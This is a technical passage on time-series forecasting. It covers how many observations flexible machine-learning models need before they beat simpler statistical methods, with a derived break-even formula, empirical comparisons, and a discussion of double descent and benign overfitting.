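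The advantage did not carry over to 24,000 quarterly series, where the random forest had a MASE of 1.20, compared with 1.16 for exponential smoothing and 1.17 for ARIMA.

### How errors compound over longer horizons

With the recursive strategy, a model that is slightly wrong one step ahead can be much more wrong several steps ahead.

Suppose a series has a known mean and one lag that matters. The true coefficient is 0.8, but the analyst's estimate is 0.9, and the last observation is 10 units above the mean. These are the expected value and the forecast, as deviations from the mean:

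| Steps ahead | True expected value | Recursive forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 18 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Write $m_h$ for the true expected value $h$ steps ahead and $e_h$ for the gap. Then

$$e_{h+1} = \hat\phi\, e_h + (\hat\phi - \phi)\, m_h$$

The first term on the right side of the equation is the inherited error, and the second is the new error from using the wrong coefficient again. At the second step they are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 8, so the gap is 1.7. The gap grows to 2.7 times its original size by the sixth step, then shrinks because both the forecast and the true expected value return to the mean.

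For a curved rule, the slope of the fitted curve takes the place of $\hat\phi$. A flexible model that bends to follow noise will have steep stretches. If the slope is 1.5, an inherited error of 1 grows to 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.4, and keeps growing while the forecasts stay in that stretch. The forecasts may also drift into combinations of lags absent from the data used to fit the model, where the curve's shape depends mostly on how the analyst built the model. A stationary linear autoregression with one lag cannot amplify inherited errors, because its slope is below one in absolute value everywhere.

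Makridakis and colleagues also forecast all 18 held-out months from the end of the fitting period, using the recursive strategy and two alternatives for the MLP. The alternatives were the direct strategy, which uses a separate network for each horizon, and a single network with 18 outputs.

| Method | sMAPE, months 1–6 (%) | sMAPE, months 13–18 (%) | sMAPE, all months (%) | MASE, all months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
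| Theta | 8.96 | 13.19 | 10.89 | 0.90 |
| ETS | 9.07 | 13.74 | 11.26 | 0.92 |
| ARIMA | 8.93 | 13.84 | 11.28 | 0.89 |
| Bayesian network, recursive | 9.39 | 14.80 | 12.09 | 0.93 |
| MLP, recursive | 9.53 | 15.00 | 12.29 | 0.96 |
| Naive 2 | 10.78 | 15.08 | 12.77 | 1.05 |
| MLP, separate networks | 9.53 | 16.08 | 12.77 | 1.01 |
| MLP, one network with 18 outputs | 10.72 | 16.20 | 13.49 | 1.08 |

The networks fell further behind on sMAPE as the horizon lengthened. The Bayesian network's error was 3.5% higher than ETS's in the first six months and 7.7% higher in the last six. On MASE, however, the two methods were almost equal, and the Bayesian network was slightly better in the last six months (1.20 against 1.21). The abstract's conclusion that statistical methods dominated on both measures at all horizons is therefore too strong.

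The MLP's forecasts were worse without recursion. With 81 months and five lags, only 59 rows are available for predicting 18 steps ahead. A network with 11 hidden units and 18 outputs has 282 weights. The extra variance appears to have increased the error by more than avoiding compounding errors reduced it.

In their 2022 paper, Makridakis and colleagues broke the results down by month. For the first month, the MLP was slightly more accurate than ETS, with an sMAPE of 7.98% compared with 8.24%. By the 18th month, its error was 17.20%, compared with 15.63% for ETS and 16.56% for Naive 2. They attribute this to the MLP learning to minimise its one-step error, and to those errors accumulating. To test the idea, they fitted Holt's exponential smoothing twice, once by minimising one-step errors and once by minimising errors over all 18 steps. The one-step version forecast better at short horizons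 and worse at long ones.

This supports the idea that the fitting target matters, but it doesn't explain why the MLP fell behind ETS, which also minimises one-step errors. Steep stretches in the network's fitted rule would produce such a result, although the study did not examine the rule's shape. But a linear rule can deteriorate quickly too. ARIMA's error grew from 8.02% to 16.46%, nearly as high as the Bayesian network's 16.82%.

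The first-month result is also hard to reconcile with the one-step test, in which the MLP was more than a point worse than ETS. One month per series gives a noisier comparison than 18, and ETS did unusually badly in that month. Even so, severe overfitting should have been visible in the first forecast.

### Training sets from 18 to 1,000 observations

The 2018 study covered a narrow range of series lengths, so it could not show whether the machine learning methods would improve with more data. Cerqueira and colleagues tested this in a 2019 paper, published in a journal in 2022. They took 90 long series and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained every method on the first 18 observations and forecast what came next, then repeated this with a growing training set until they reached the end of the series.

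The machine learning methods, which included random forests, Gaussian processes and a penalised linear regression, used ten lags. A series of 18 observations therefore gives only eight training rows, fewer than the 11 coefficients of an ordinary linear autoregression with ten lags. A series of 144 observations, the longest in M3, gives 134 rows, and one of 1,000 gives 990.

Cerqueira and colleagues ranked the methods on each of the 90 series, with rank 1 for the most accurate, and averaged each method's ranks at each training size. For one-step forecasts, the statistical methods had the best average ranks at the sample sizes found in M3, but the machine learning methods' ranks improved as the training sets grew and eventually overtook them. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the machine learning methods did not overtake the statistical ones, even with the largest training sets. The researchers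 don't give a sample size at which the lead changes.

The one-step result is consistent with overfitting. The comparison uses the same series at each length, so differences between kinds of series cannot explain the change in ranking. The 18-step result is harder to interpret. It could be due to compounding errors, or the series may contain little non-linear structure that is still useful so far ahead.

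An average rank doesn't show how large the differences between methods are. For example, Liao, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Forecasting Techniques for Hardware Errors on a Large-scale HPC System*, forecast the daily number of minor hardware errors on a supercomputer one step ahead, using 2,417 daily values, 80% of them for training. Among eight methods, an LSTM came first with a mean absolute error of 0.05397 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a linear autoregression came fourth with 0.05430. The error differed by 0.6% between first and fourth place, but more than doubled between seventh and eighth.

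Liao and colleagues also tested a linear ARIMA model, which they refitted at every step to only the latest 100 observations. It came third, with an error 0.2% above that of the first-place LSTM, which had more than 1,900 training observations. The comparison slightly favours the statistical methods, because they report the best of several settings for those methods. It also covers only one series, but it shows that a flexible method can rank first on a long series without forecasting noticeably better than a linear model.

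The choice of methods also limits the conclusions from the learning curves. The curves include no neural networks, although these were central to the 2018 study. The penalised linear regression produces a straight-line rule, so any improvement in its rank is not evidence for more flexible functional forms.

Long series also differ from short ones in the kind of data they contain. A monthly series with 1,000 observations would cover 83 years, so most series this long consist of daily, hourly or more frequent measurements. These often have repeating cycles and a stable physical process behind them. Machine learning may therefore not have the same advantage on monthly sales, even at the same sample size.

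Later work has generally accepted the point about sample size. *ModelRadar* (2025), a paper on more detailed forecast evaluation, describes the 2018 study as biased towards small samples in which neural networks have far too many parameters. It contrasts that study with the M5 competition on retail sales, where machine learning methods won. The leading M5 methods, however, learned from many series together.

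### Newer tests of history length

Two 2026 studies shorten the history available to a forecaster and measure the effect in error units instead of ranks. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) forecasts the monthly M4 series from the last 24, 48 or 96 observations and from the full history. It always computes the MASE denominator from the full history, so the score changes only when the forecast does.

| Method | Last 24 | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
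|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |

The average of three classical methods improved by 13% when the history grew from 24 to 48 months, and by less than 3% when it grew from 48 months to the full history. With 24 months there are only two observations for each calendar month, so even methods with few parameters estimate the seasonal pattern badly. ARIMA on its own, which also requires selecting a model from those two years of data, had a MASE of 1.175.

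TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecaster from Google, had the lower error with 24 months of data, when it could rely on patterns learned from other series, but had no advantage with the full history. The study did not test whether the difference at 24 months could be due to chance. It also could not rule out that some of the M4 series were in the pretrained models' training data.

*SynForecast* (2026) varied the history length for two flexible methods: NHITS, a neural network, and LightGBM, which adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The study compared training from scratch on real observations with training on artificial series. Depending on the data, training on real observations became better at between 84 and 317 observations for NHITS, and between 66 and 263 for LightGBM.

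With the shortest histories, the NHITS network trained from scratch was less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast on all but the weekly data. It improved with more observations, which is again consistent with overfitting. However, the crossing points only show when real data become more useful than artificial data, and an automatic exponential smoothing procedure was more accurate than both kinds of training at this scale. The crossings also depend on the training method, and *SynForecast* acknowledges that better control of flexibility could move them.

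More history can also make forecasts worse. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) divided Ontario's COVID-19 record into successive periods and made a two-week forecast at the end of the third. Both ARIMA and XGBoost, another method that adds trees together, had lower percentage errors when they used only the most recent period. Adding the second period raised XGBoost's error especially sharply. The likely reason is that transmission, testing and policy had changed, so the older data came from a different process.

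The result comes from one forecast window on one series, and the paper offers the changed conditions as an explanation without testing it separately. If the explanation is right, a record can contain far more observations than are useful for forecasting. An analyst with three years of daily data may have only a few months from the current process, and a flexible method will fit the outdated patterns as readily as the current ones.

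## How many observations flexibility needs

In tests by Cerqueira and colleagues on 90 time series, machine learning methods overtook statistical ones at one-step forecasting once they had enough observations. The break-even sample size is the number of observations at which a flexible method's expected error first matches a simpler method's. It depends on how many more quantities the flexible method estimates and how much real pattern they capture, so a figure from those 90 series would not transfer to others.

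Software can often fit a model to far fewer observations than are needed to estimate it well. A monthly autoregression with 12 lags and a constant has 13 coefficients, so least squares needs at least 13 rows. The first 12 months only supply lags, so 25 months of data are enough to compute the fit. But to keep estimation error from adding more than 5% to the noise variance, the model needs about 260 rows, or almost 23 years of data. Whether it then forecasts better than a simpler model also depends on how much of the predictable pattern the simpler model misses.

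### Enough data to compute a fit

Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, discuss the minimum number of observations for three types of seasonal model. Their article is the source of the 17-month minimum for monthly exponential smoothing in *Know your time series*, and it also gives a minimum of nine quarters for quarterly data. A model with a trend and a seasonal pattern has 16 quantities for monthly data and eight for quarterly data, and each minimum is one more than that number.

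According to Foresight (2007), the journal that published the article, seasonal estimates from fewer observations than the minimum have infinite margins of error. At the minimum, the margins are finite but can still be very wide. In a 17-month series, only five calendar months appear twice, so the estimate for each of the other seven depends on a single observation. Hyndman and Kostenko say that the minimum does not ensure adequate estimates, and that the amount of extra data required depends on the noise.

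Published minimums also differ. *Know your time series* elsewhere gives a minimum of 24 months for capturing monthly seasonality. SAS's *Data Requirements*, the documentation for a forecasting procedure, allows 15 observations for an autoregressive method with up to 13 lags and a linear trend. A table of 13 lags built from 15 observations would have two complete rows. The documentation warns that results may be poor without much more data than the minimum.

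### The rule of 30 observations

Some textbooks recommend at least 30 observations for ARIMA. Rob Hyndman rejects this rule in the Hyndsight blog post *Fitting models to short time series*, saying there is "no justification whatever" for the number. The required sample size increases with the number of parameters and the amount of noise, but a fixed minimum ignores the noise and often the number of parameters.

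The first M-competition, a forerunner of M3, included 144 series with fewer than 20 observations. Hyndman used an automatic ARIMA procedure based on AIC to choose a model for each. It chose models with no parameters for 32 series, one parameter for 95, two for 15 and three for 2. *Forecasting very short time series*, a section of Hyndman's textbook with George Athanasopoulos, repeats the exercise and reports corresponding counts of 54, 73, 15 and 2. A change in the software may explain the difference. In both versions, the procedure chose a model with more than one parameter for only 17 of the 144 series.

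These counts show which models the criterion selected, not how well those models forecast. Hyndman's explanation is that on such short series, estimation error spoils the forecasts of any model with more than one or two parameters.

Another rule of thumb is to have two years of history for every year of forecast. R-bloggers' *Time horizon in forecasting, and rules of thumb* discusses a reader's question about whether this rule has any theoretical basis. The rule accounts for the horizon, but it has the same weakness as the rule of 30, because it gives the same answer for a smooth series and a very noisy one.

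### Deriving the break-even point

Suppose a simple linear model has $p$ coefficients, and a flexible one has the same $p$ plus $k$ more. Let σ² be the flexible model's noise variance, the error it would have if its coefficients were perfect. The simple model's error with perfect coefficients is higher, at $\sigma^2(1 + \Delta)$, because it misses whatever the extra coefficients capture. Treating the missed pattern as additional noise and applying the large-sample formula to both models gives these expected errors:

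$$\text{simple: } \sigma^2(1+\Delta)\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{flexible: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p+k}{n}\right)$$

The flexible model's error is lower when $\Delta(1 + p/n)$ exceeds $k/n$. Multiplying by $n$ and rearranging gives

$$n > \frac{k}{\Delta} - p$$

In an autoregression, $n$ counts rows of the table of lags.

Take a series with a known mean in which each value is $\phi$ times the previous one plus noise. Forecasting the mean requires no estimation, so $p = 0$, and a first-order autoregression has one extra coefficient. The variance of the series is $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, so $\Delta = \phi^2/(1-\phi^2)$. The autoregression becomes as accurate as the mean forecast at about 24 observations when $\phi = 0.2$ and, as in the earlier example, 99 when $\phi = 0.1$. Halving the coefficient roughly quadruples the number of observations needed.

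It is often easier to use $r$, the share of the simple model's remaining variance that the extra coefficients explain, where $\Delta = r/(1-r)$. Ten extra coefficients that explain 5% of that variance need about 190 observations. The network used by Makridakis and colleagues had up to 78 weights. If each weight added as much estimation variance as a linear coefficient and together they explained the same 5%, a 78-weight network would need about 1,480 observations, or 123 years of monthly data.

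The exact formula for independent Gaussian inputs leads to a slightly higher break-even point, $k/r + p + 1$. The difference is largest, in proportion, when the pattern is strong and the break-even sample is therefore small:

| Extra coefficients, $k$ | Share of variance explained, $r$ | Break-even, large-sample formula | Break-even, exact for independent Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 24 | 26 |
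| 1 | 1% | 99 | 101 |
| 10 | 20% | 40 | 51 |
| 10 | 5% | 190 | 201 |
| 78 | 20% | 312 | 391 |
| 78 | 5% | 1,482 | 1,561 |

An analyst with a fixed number of observations can instead use the formula to find how much of the variance extra coefficients must explain to break even. With 126 observations, the most available for fitting in any M3 series, ten extra coefficients must explain 8% of the variance and 78 must explain 62%. With 19 observations, even one must explain about 5%, which is consistent with AIC selecting very small models in Hyndman's exercise.

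If the other 11 lags explain 20% of the variance that a one-lag model leaves unexplained, the exact formula gives a break-even point between the one-lag model and the 12-lag autoregression of 58 rows, or less than six years of data. The 12-lag model's coefficients are still poorly estimated at that point, but the one-lag model omits so much that it does no better. If the other lags explain only 1%, the break-even point is about 1,100 rows, or more than 90 years.

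At the break-even sample size, the extra coefficients do not yet reduce the expected error. When $p = 0$, the flexible model achieves half of its potential advantage at twice that sample size and nine-tenths at ten times. If ten extra coefficients explain 5% of the variance, they reduce the expected error by about 2.5% with 380 observations but increase it by 5% with 95.

The break-even point is also hard to recognise from the data. When the flexible model has one extra coefficient, the break-even point is the sample size at which that coefficient's true value equals the standard error of its estimate. At that sample size, a test at the 5% level would detect the coefficient only about 17% of the time.

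### Where the formula stops applying

The derivation assumes least-squares fits for both models, a stable process and $n$ well above $p + k$. It also assumes that the flexible model can represent everything the simple one can. If a tree approximates a straight-line rule with a few steps, its error with perfect settings is higher than the linear model's, so $\Delta$ is negative and the tree has no break-even point. The formula also does not cover pretrained forecasters, because they use information from other series.

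A penalty can remove the break-even point altogether. Suppose ridge regression shrinks all $k$ extra coefficients to a fraction $s$ of their least-squares values, and the inputs are uncorrelated. The expected error above σ², as a fraction of σ², is then

$$(1-s)^2\Delta + s^2\frac{k}{n}$$

With $s = 0$ this is the simple model's excess error, and with $s = 1$ it is the unpenalised flexible model's. The best value of $s$, $\Delta/(\Delta + k/n)$, lies between them and gives a lower error than either. When ten coefficients explain 5% of the variance and there are 95 observations, half the break-even sample size, the excess error is 5.3% of σ² for the simple model, 10.5% for least squares and 3.5% for the flexible model with the best $s$.

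An analyst who chooses the amount of shrinkage from the same short series will lose some of the gain from shrinkage, and possibly all of it. Hyndman notes that the LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets some of them to zero, can fit a model with more parameters than observations, but that this does not guarantee good forecasts.

Effective degrees of freedom are only a rough substitute for $k$ in trees, nearest neighbours and networks, because the best level of flexibility for these methods increases with more data.

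### Methods that assume only smoothness

Some methods assume only that the true rule is smooth, and estimate its value by averaging the outcomes of all rows whose lags are within a distance $w$ of the current lags. A slope in the true rule causes little error, because the errors from rows on opposite sides largely cancel. Errors from curvature do not cancel, and they produce a bias proportional to $w^2$, or a squared bias proportional to $w^4$.

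The number of rows within that distance is proportional to $nw^p$, where $p$ is the number of lags, so the variance of the average is proportional to $1/(nw^p)$. A wider window increases the squared bias and reduces the variance. Setting the two equal gives $w = n^{-1/(4+p)}$, and the error above the noise variance then shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-4/(4+p)}$$

For a linear model of the correct form, halving this excess error takes twice as many observations. For the averaging method it takes 2.4 times as many with one lag and 11 times as many with ten. The table shows how many observations would match the accuracy of 100 observations with one lag, ignoring the constants in front of the rate:

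| Lags | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 250 |
| 3 | 630 |
| 5 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 400,000 |

This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. With ten lags spread evenly over their ranges, a box around the current values must cover 79% of each lag's range to contain a tenth of the rows. Rows that far away are not similar to the current ones in any useful sense.

The figures in the table are orders of magnitude, because the constants depend on the noise and on how sharply the rule curves. Real lags are also less spread out than the calculation assumes. In a persistent series, neighbouring values are similar, so the rows cluster and more of them lie close to the current one, which can reduce the number of observations needed. Additional assumptions can reduce it too. If the forecast is a sum of separate smooth curves, one for each lag, the rate for a single lag applies and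 only the constant grows with the number of lags.

### Forecasting animal populations

Ecologists often have very short series, because many surveys count animals once a year. For *Complexity is costly* (2014), Ward, Holmes and colleagues assembled 2,379 series of vertebrate populations, each with at least 25 consecutive observations. They fitted 49 models to the logarithms of all but the last five values, then forecast those five. The models included ARIMA, smooth curves, neural networks, random forests and Simplex projection, a nearest-neighbour method.

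For birds, mammals and marine fish, the best models did at most slightly better than repeating the last observation. Even estimating an average yearly change helped little. The changes in these series were negatively correlated from one year to the next, a pattern that a one-lag model could have used. But with 20 changes, a lag coefficient has to exceed about 0.22 in size before estimating it gives better forecasts than leaving it out, and errors in the counts make the estimate worse.

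Neural networks, local regression and S-MAP (which gives nearby rows more weight) were among the worst methods. A straight line fitted to time also forecast badly, although it has only two coefficients. Ward and colleagues think the line and the networks failed because their forecasts were not tied to the last observation. Overfitting therefore probably accounts for only part of the gap.

The results were different for pink and sockeye salmon, whose life histories produce regular population cycles. For these species, ARIMA models clearly beat repeating the last observation. Simplex projection and random forests did as well as the ARIMA models, and neural networks also did well. On less cyclic salmon, the same flexible methods did worse than repeating the last observation. A strong cycle raises $\Delta$, so a flexible method can be worth using on a series that would otherwise be too short.

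Ward and colleagues did not shorten or lengthen individual series, so their study doesn't show how long a series must be before a flexible model forecasts as well as a simple one. Series length was not among the variables selected to explain forecast errors, although they had expected longer series to be easier to forecast. Chevalier and Knape (2019), in *The cost of complexity in forecasts of population abundances*, found that borrowing information from other sites reduced the loss of forecast accuracy from complexity but did not eliminate it.

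### When the correct model forecast badly

Flexible methods have also forecast more accurately than a model of the correct form. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) simulated noisy populations from known equations, then fitted the same equations to the data with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters. The fitted parameters were often far from the true ones, and the forecasts were inaccurate. A method that assumed no equations and used a table of lags gave the most accurate short-term forecasts.

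Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, traced the failure to the fitting procedure. They studied the simplest of the four population models, in which the population $N_t$ grows at a rate $r$ up to a limit $K$:

$$N_{t+1} = r N_t\left(1 - \frac{N_t}{K}\right)$$

At a growth rate of $r = 3.7$, this equation is chaotic, like the Lorenz model, so paths that start close together soon separate. Hartig and Dormann simulated 50 series of 100 values, with a little noise in the growth and much more in the counts. They fitted models to the first 50 values of each series and tested them on the rest.

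After many steps, a path from the true equation is unrelated to the observed one. If the series has standard deviation $s$, the typical gap between two unrelated paths is $\sqrt2\,s$, while the typical gap between the series and a constant at its mean is only $s$. Fitting the parameters with a single path through all 50 values therefore tends to produce a wrong growth rate that gives a stable population, with the remaining variation treated as errors in the counts.

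Hartig and Dormann divided the 50 values into ten segments of five and gave each its own starting population. Paths have little time to diverge in five steps. Estimates of the growth rate became almost unbiased, and forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with the true parameters. This version did better even though it had to estimate ten starting populations instead of one.

The short-term forecasts were also better than those Perretti and colleagues had published for the model-free methods. Hartig and Dormann did not run those methods themselves, and tested only one of the four population models. As in the original procedure, they started their forecasts from the true population, which a real forecaster would not know. The result is good evidence that the fitting method caused the failure for that population model, but weaker evidence about the other three.

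The break-even formula would not have predicted this failure, because it assumes that the fitting procedure makes good use of the data. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* points out that, in real ecosystems, a model of specified form can also forecast worse than a nonparametric one because its equations differ from the actual dynamics. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared 14 autoregressive, statistical and mechanistic models on varied simulated epidemics, and each was the best for some forecasts and the worst for others.

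### Data requirements in clinical prediction

Medical researchers have measured data requirements more directly, although for independent patients rather than time series. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, used three groups of patients with 7 to 12 predictors of a yes-or-no outcome. They copied each group 6 to 20 times and generated new outcomes from each of five fitted models, so each method could learn from outcomes that suited it. They trained all five methods on samples of increasing size and repeated each step 100 times.

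Van der Ploeg and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a patient who has the outcome receives a higher predicted risk than one who does not. They looked for the sample size at which the AUC on the training sample was less than 0.01 above the AUC on other patients. They expressed sample size as events per variable, the number of patients with the outcome divided by the number of predictors.

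| Patients | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | 55–127 for four of the five sets of outcomes | 850 for one set, not reached for the others |
| Traumatic brain injury | 18–23 | 163 for one set, not reached for the others |
| Minor head injury | 14–28 for three sets, not reached for the others | Not reached |

Support vector machines and neural networks also needed far more data than logistic regression. Van der Ploeg and colleagues concluded that modern methods may need more than ten times as many events per variable to reach a stable AUC and a small gap.

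That figure describes how much data a method needs before its training accuracy can be trusted, not a break-even sample size. Random forests performed about as well as logistic regression on patients outside the training sample, so the large gap between the forests' training and test accuracy exaggerates the harm from overfitting.

The methods mostly used default settings and the data were not strongly non-linear, which limited what flexible methods could gain. Copying patients increased flexible methods' potential gain, because it put patients with identical predictors in both the training and test samples. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* simulates the required sample size for each method instead of applying one method's rule to another, and covers penalised regressions, gradient boosting and forests with shallow or deep trees.

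### What changes the requirement

More noise increases the number of observations needed when the pattern has a fixed size, like a seasonal cycle. Doubling the noise variance halves $\Delta$ and doubles the break-even sample size. In an autoregression, however, larger shocks also produce larger movements for the lags to predict, so $\Delta$ depends only on the coefficients. Measurement error, by contrast, hides the real movements and adds nothing that the lags can predict.

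A series is usually less predictable at longer horizons. In a one-lag autoregression with coefficient $\phi = 0.2$, the last value explains 4% of the variance one step ahead but only 0.16% two steps ahead. A separate regression for the second step needs more than 600 observations to forecast better than the mean. Squaring the estimated one-step coefficient needs only about 110, because it assumes that the same one-lag rule governs both steps.

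Estimating a separate level for each period of the year uses 51 degrees of freedom in weekly data and 11 in monthly data. Hyndman suggests Fourier terms, which build the yearly pattern from a few smooth waves and use fewer coefficients. In the earlier comparison between a single wave and 12 monthly averages, the averages become more accurate only after 90 months of data.

Textbooks give different advice about keeping old data when a process may have changed. *Forecasting very long time series*, another section of Hyndman's textbook, says that simple models often work well as approximations up to about 200 observations, but their differences from the true process become more obvious in longer series. It suggests fitting an inflexible model to the most recent data when an analyst needs only the next few forecasts. *Know your time series* advises keeping old data, because exponential smoothing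 can adapt to change and a longer record contains more unusual events. The two recommendations suit different models, because a regression with fixed coefficients gives old and new rows equal weight, while exponential smoothing already gives old values less.

| Factor | Effect on the observations needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Rises in proportion to the noise variance if the pattern has a fixed size | Doubling the noise variance raises 190 to 380 |
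| Extra coefficients | Rises in proportion to their number if they explain the same share of variance | At 5% explained, 10 need about 190 and 78 need about 1,480 |
| Horizon | Usually rises, because less of the future value is predictable | With $\phi = 0.2$, 24 for one step and about 110 for two with the recursive strategy |
| Seasonality | Rises with the number of seasonal coefficients and falls with the strength of the pattern | Monthly averages overtake a single wave at 90 months if the wave's squared bias is 0.1σ², and at 45 if it is 0.2σ² |
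| Change over time | Old observations may not count towards the requirement | If only the last 60 months reflect the current process, a model that needs 190 is still 130 short |

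## Models with more parameters than observations

The break-even formula assumes that observations far outnumber coefficients. Under that assumption, a model with thousands of extra coefficients needs many thousands of observations before it forecasts better than a simple one. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that deep neural networks can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well. The formula does not cover such models. Once coefficients outnumber observations, adding more coefficients can lower the expected error. Some economists have concluded that even a forecaster with 12 monthly observations should use thousands of coefficients.

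### Double descent

When least squares has more coefficients than observations, infinitely many solutions fit every observation exactly, and the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. The usual choice is the smallest-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Ridge regression approaches it as the penalty shrinks to zero, so economists call the method ridgeless regression. Gradient descent ends at the same solution if every coefficient starts at zero, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) points out, so an analyst can use this rule without knowing it.

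An exact fit can be almost harmless if it spreads the noise over many coefficients, as an example with a single row of data shows. Suppose the outcome in that row is 3, all of it noise, and each of the $p$ inputs is 1 or −1 at random. The smallest-norm solution gives every coefficient a size of $3/p$ and the same sign as its input, so the $p$ contributions add up to exactly 3. In a new row the inputs have new random signs, so most of the contributions cancel when $p$ is large, and the forecast has a typical size of $3/\sqrt p$. That is 3 with one input, 0.3 with 100 and 0.03 with 10,000.

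With $n$ rows, let $X$ be the table of inputs and $\varepsilon$ the list of noise values. The noise contributes $X'(XX')^{-1}\varepsilon$ to the smallest-norm coefficients. For independent Gaussian inputs with equal variances, the variance this adds to a forecast is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p - n - 1}$$

when $p$ exceeds $n + 1$. This is the exact formula for small models, $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$, with $p$ and $n$ exchanged. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, use a large-sample version from Hastie and colleagues, $\sigma^2/(\gamma - 1)$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of parameters to observations.

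For 40 rows of pure noise and inputs that predict nothing, the two formulas give these errors:

| Inputs, $p$ | In-sample error | Expected error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 10 | 0.75σ² | 1.34σ² |
| 20 | 0.50σ² | 2.05σ² |
| 38 | 0.05σ² | 39σ² |
| 40 | 0 | infinite |
| 42 | 0 | 41σ² |
| 80 | 0 | 2.03σ² |
| 400 | 0 | 1.11σ² |
| 4,000 | 0 | 1.01σ² |

This pattern is called double descent because, in problems with a real signal, the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as parameters are added. At the peak, only one solution fits every observation, and its coefficients are very large. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) attributes the second fall to the growing number of exact solutions, which makes it possible to choose one with smaller coefficients.

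In this example, the error in the second descent falls back to that of a model that always forecasts zero. The model with 4,000 inputs reaches this error because its forecasts are very close to zero.

The smallest-norm solution dilutes real patterns in the same way. Suppose the inputs explain a variance of $S$, spread evenly over all $p$ of them. The sample reveals only $n$ of the $p$ directions in which the inputs vary, so the squared bias is $S(1 - n/p)$. Always forecasting zero has a squared bias of $S$ and no variance. The exact fit is therefore better only if

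$$\frac{S}{\sigma^2} > \frac{p}{p-n-1}$$

The right-hand side is always greater than 1, so an exact fit cannot beat a forecast of zero unless the inputs explain more than half of the variation, which is rare in short economic series.

### When an exact fit does little harm

The outlook is better when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Bartlett and colleagues worked out when the smallest-norm solution is nearly as accurate as the best possible linear rule, despite fitting the noise. This is benign overfitting. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, and set aside the $k$ strongest. Two effective ranks describe the rest:

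$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}} \qquad\qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Take the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant multiple of $n$. Apart from constants, the noise then adds

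$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right)$$

to the expected error. For this to be small, there must be few strong directions compared with the number of observations, and a great many weak ones. The total variance of the inputs must also be small compared with $n$ times the largest $\lambda$, or the solution will shrink the real pattern too much.

Suppose the data have 100 rows, five directions with a variance of 1, and 10,000 directions with a variance of 0.001. The two terms are 5/100 and 100/10,000, so the noise adds roughly 0.06σ². Only 0.01σ² of this comes from the weak directions that make the exact fit possible.

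The weak directions act as a ridge penalty on the strong ones. Their variances add up to 10, so the smallest-norm solution fits the five strong directions almost exactly as ridge regression with $\lambda = 10$ would. It keeps about 100/110, or 91%, of the least-squares fit along each of them and fits the residuals with the 10,000 weak directions. An analyst could get nearly the same forecasts from five inputs and an explicit penalty. The solution works well if the real pattern lies in the five strong directions, but it recovers only about 1% of a pattern that lies in the weak ones.

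These results assume independent observations. Nakakita and Imaizumi extended them to dependent data in *Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Models with Over-Parameterization* (2022). When correlations over time die out quickly, the error of an exact fit shrinks at the same rate as with independent data. When correlations fade very slowly, known as long memory, the error shrinks more slowly. Even when the rates are equal, the errors can still differ, and a result about how errors shrink as samples grow gives little assurance about a series of 40 values.

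A single short series can't easily meet the conditions using lags alone, because each extra lag removes a row. With 40 observations, using 30 lags leaves ten rows, or only three inputs per row. To get hundreds of inputs per row, the analyst has to create them, usually as non-linear functions of a few original variables.

### Twelve months of stock returns

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) use models with more parameters than observations to predict US stock market returns. They argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are compared with these larger models.

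The series is the monthly return on a broad index of US shares from 1926 to 2020. The 15 predictors include the dividend-price ratio, inflation, interest rates and the previous month's return. Kelly and colleagues turned these into random Fourier features. Each feature is the sine or cosine of a weighted sum of the 15 predictors, with weights drawn at random. Kelly describes the result as a two-layer neural network in which the first layer's weights stay at their random values and only the second layer's are fitted.

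In the most extreme version, the model trained on 12 months of returns and used up to 12,000 features, or 1,000 for each observation. Ridge penalties ranged from 0.001 to 1,000. Each month, the model forecast the next month's return, and a simulated investor took a position in the market proportional to the forecast. The training window then moved forward by a month.

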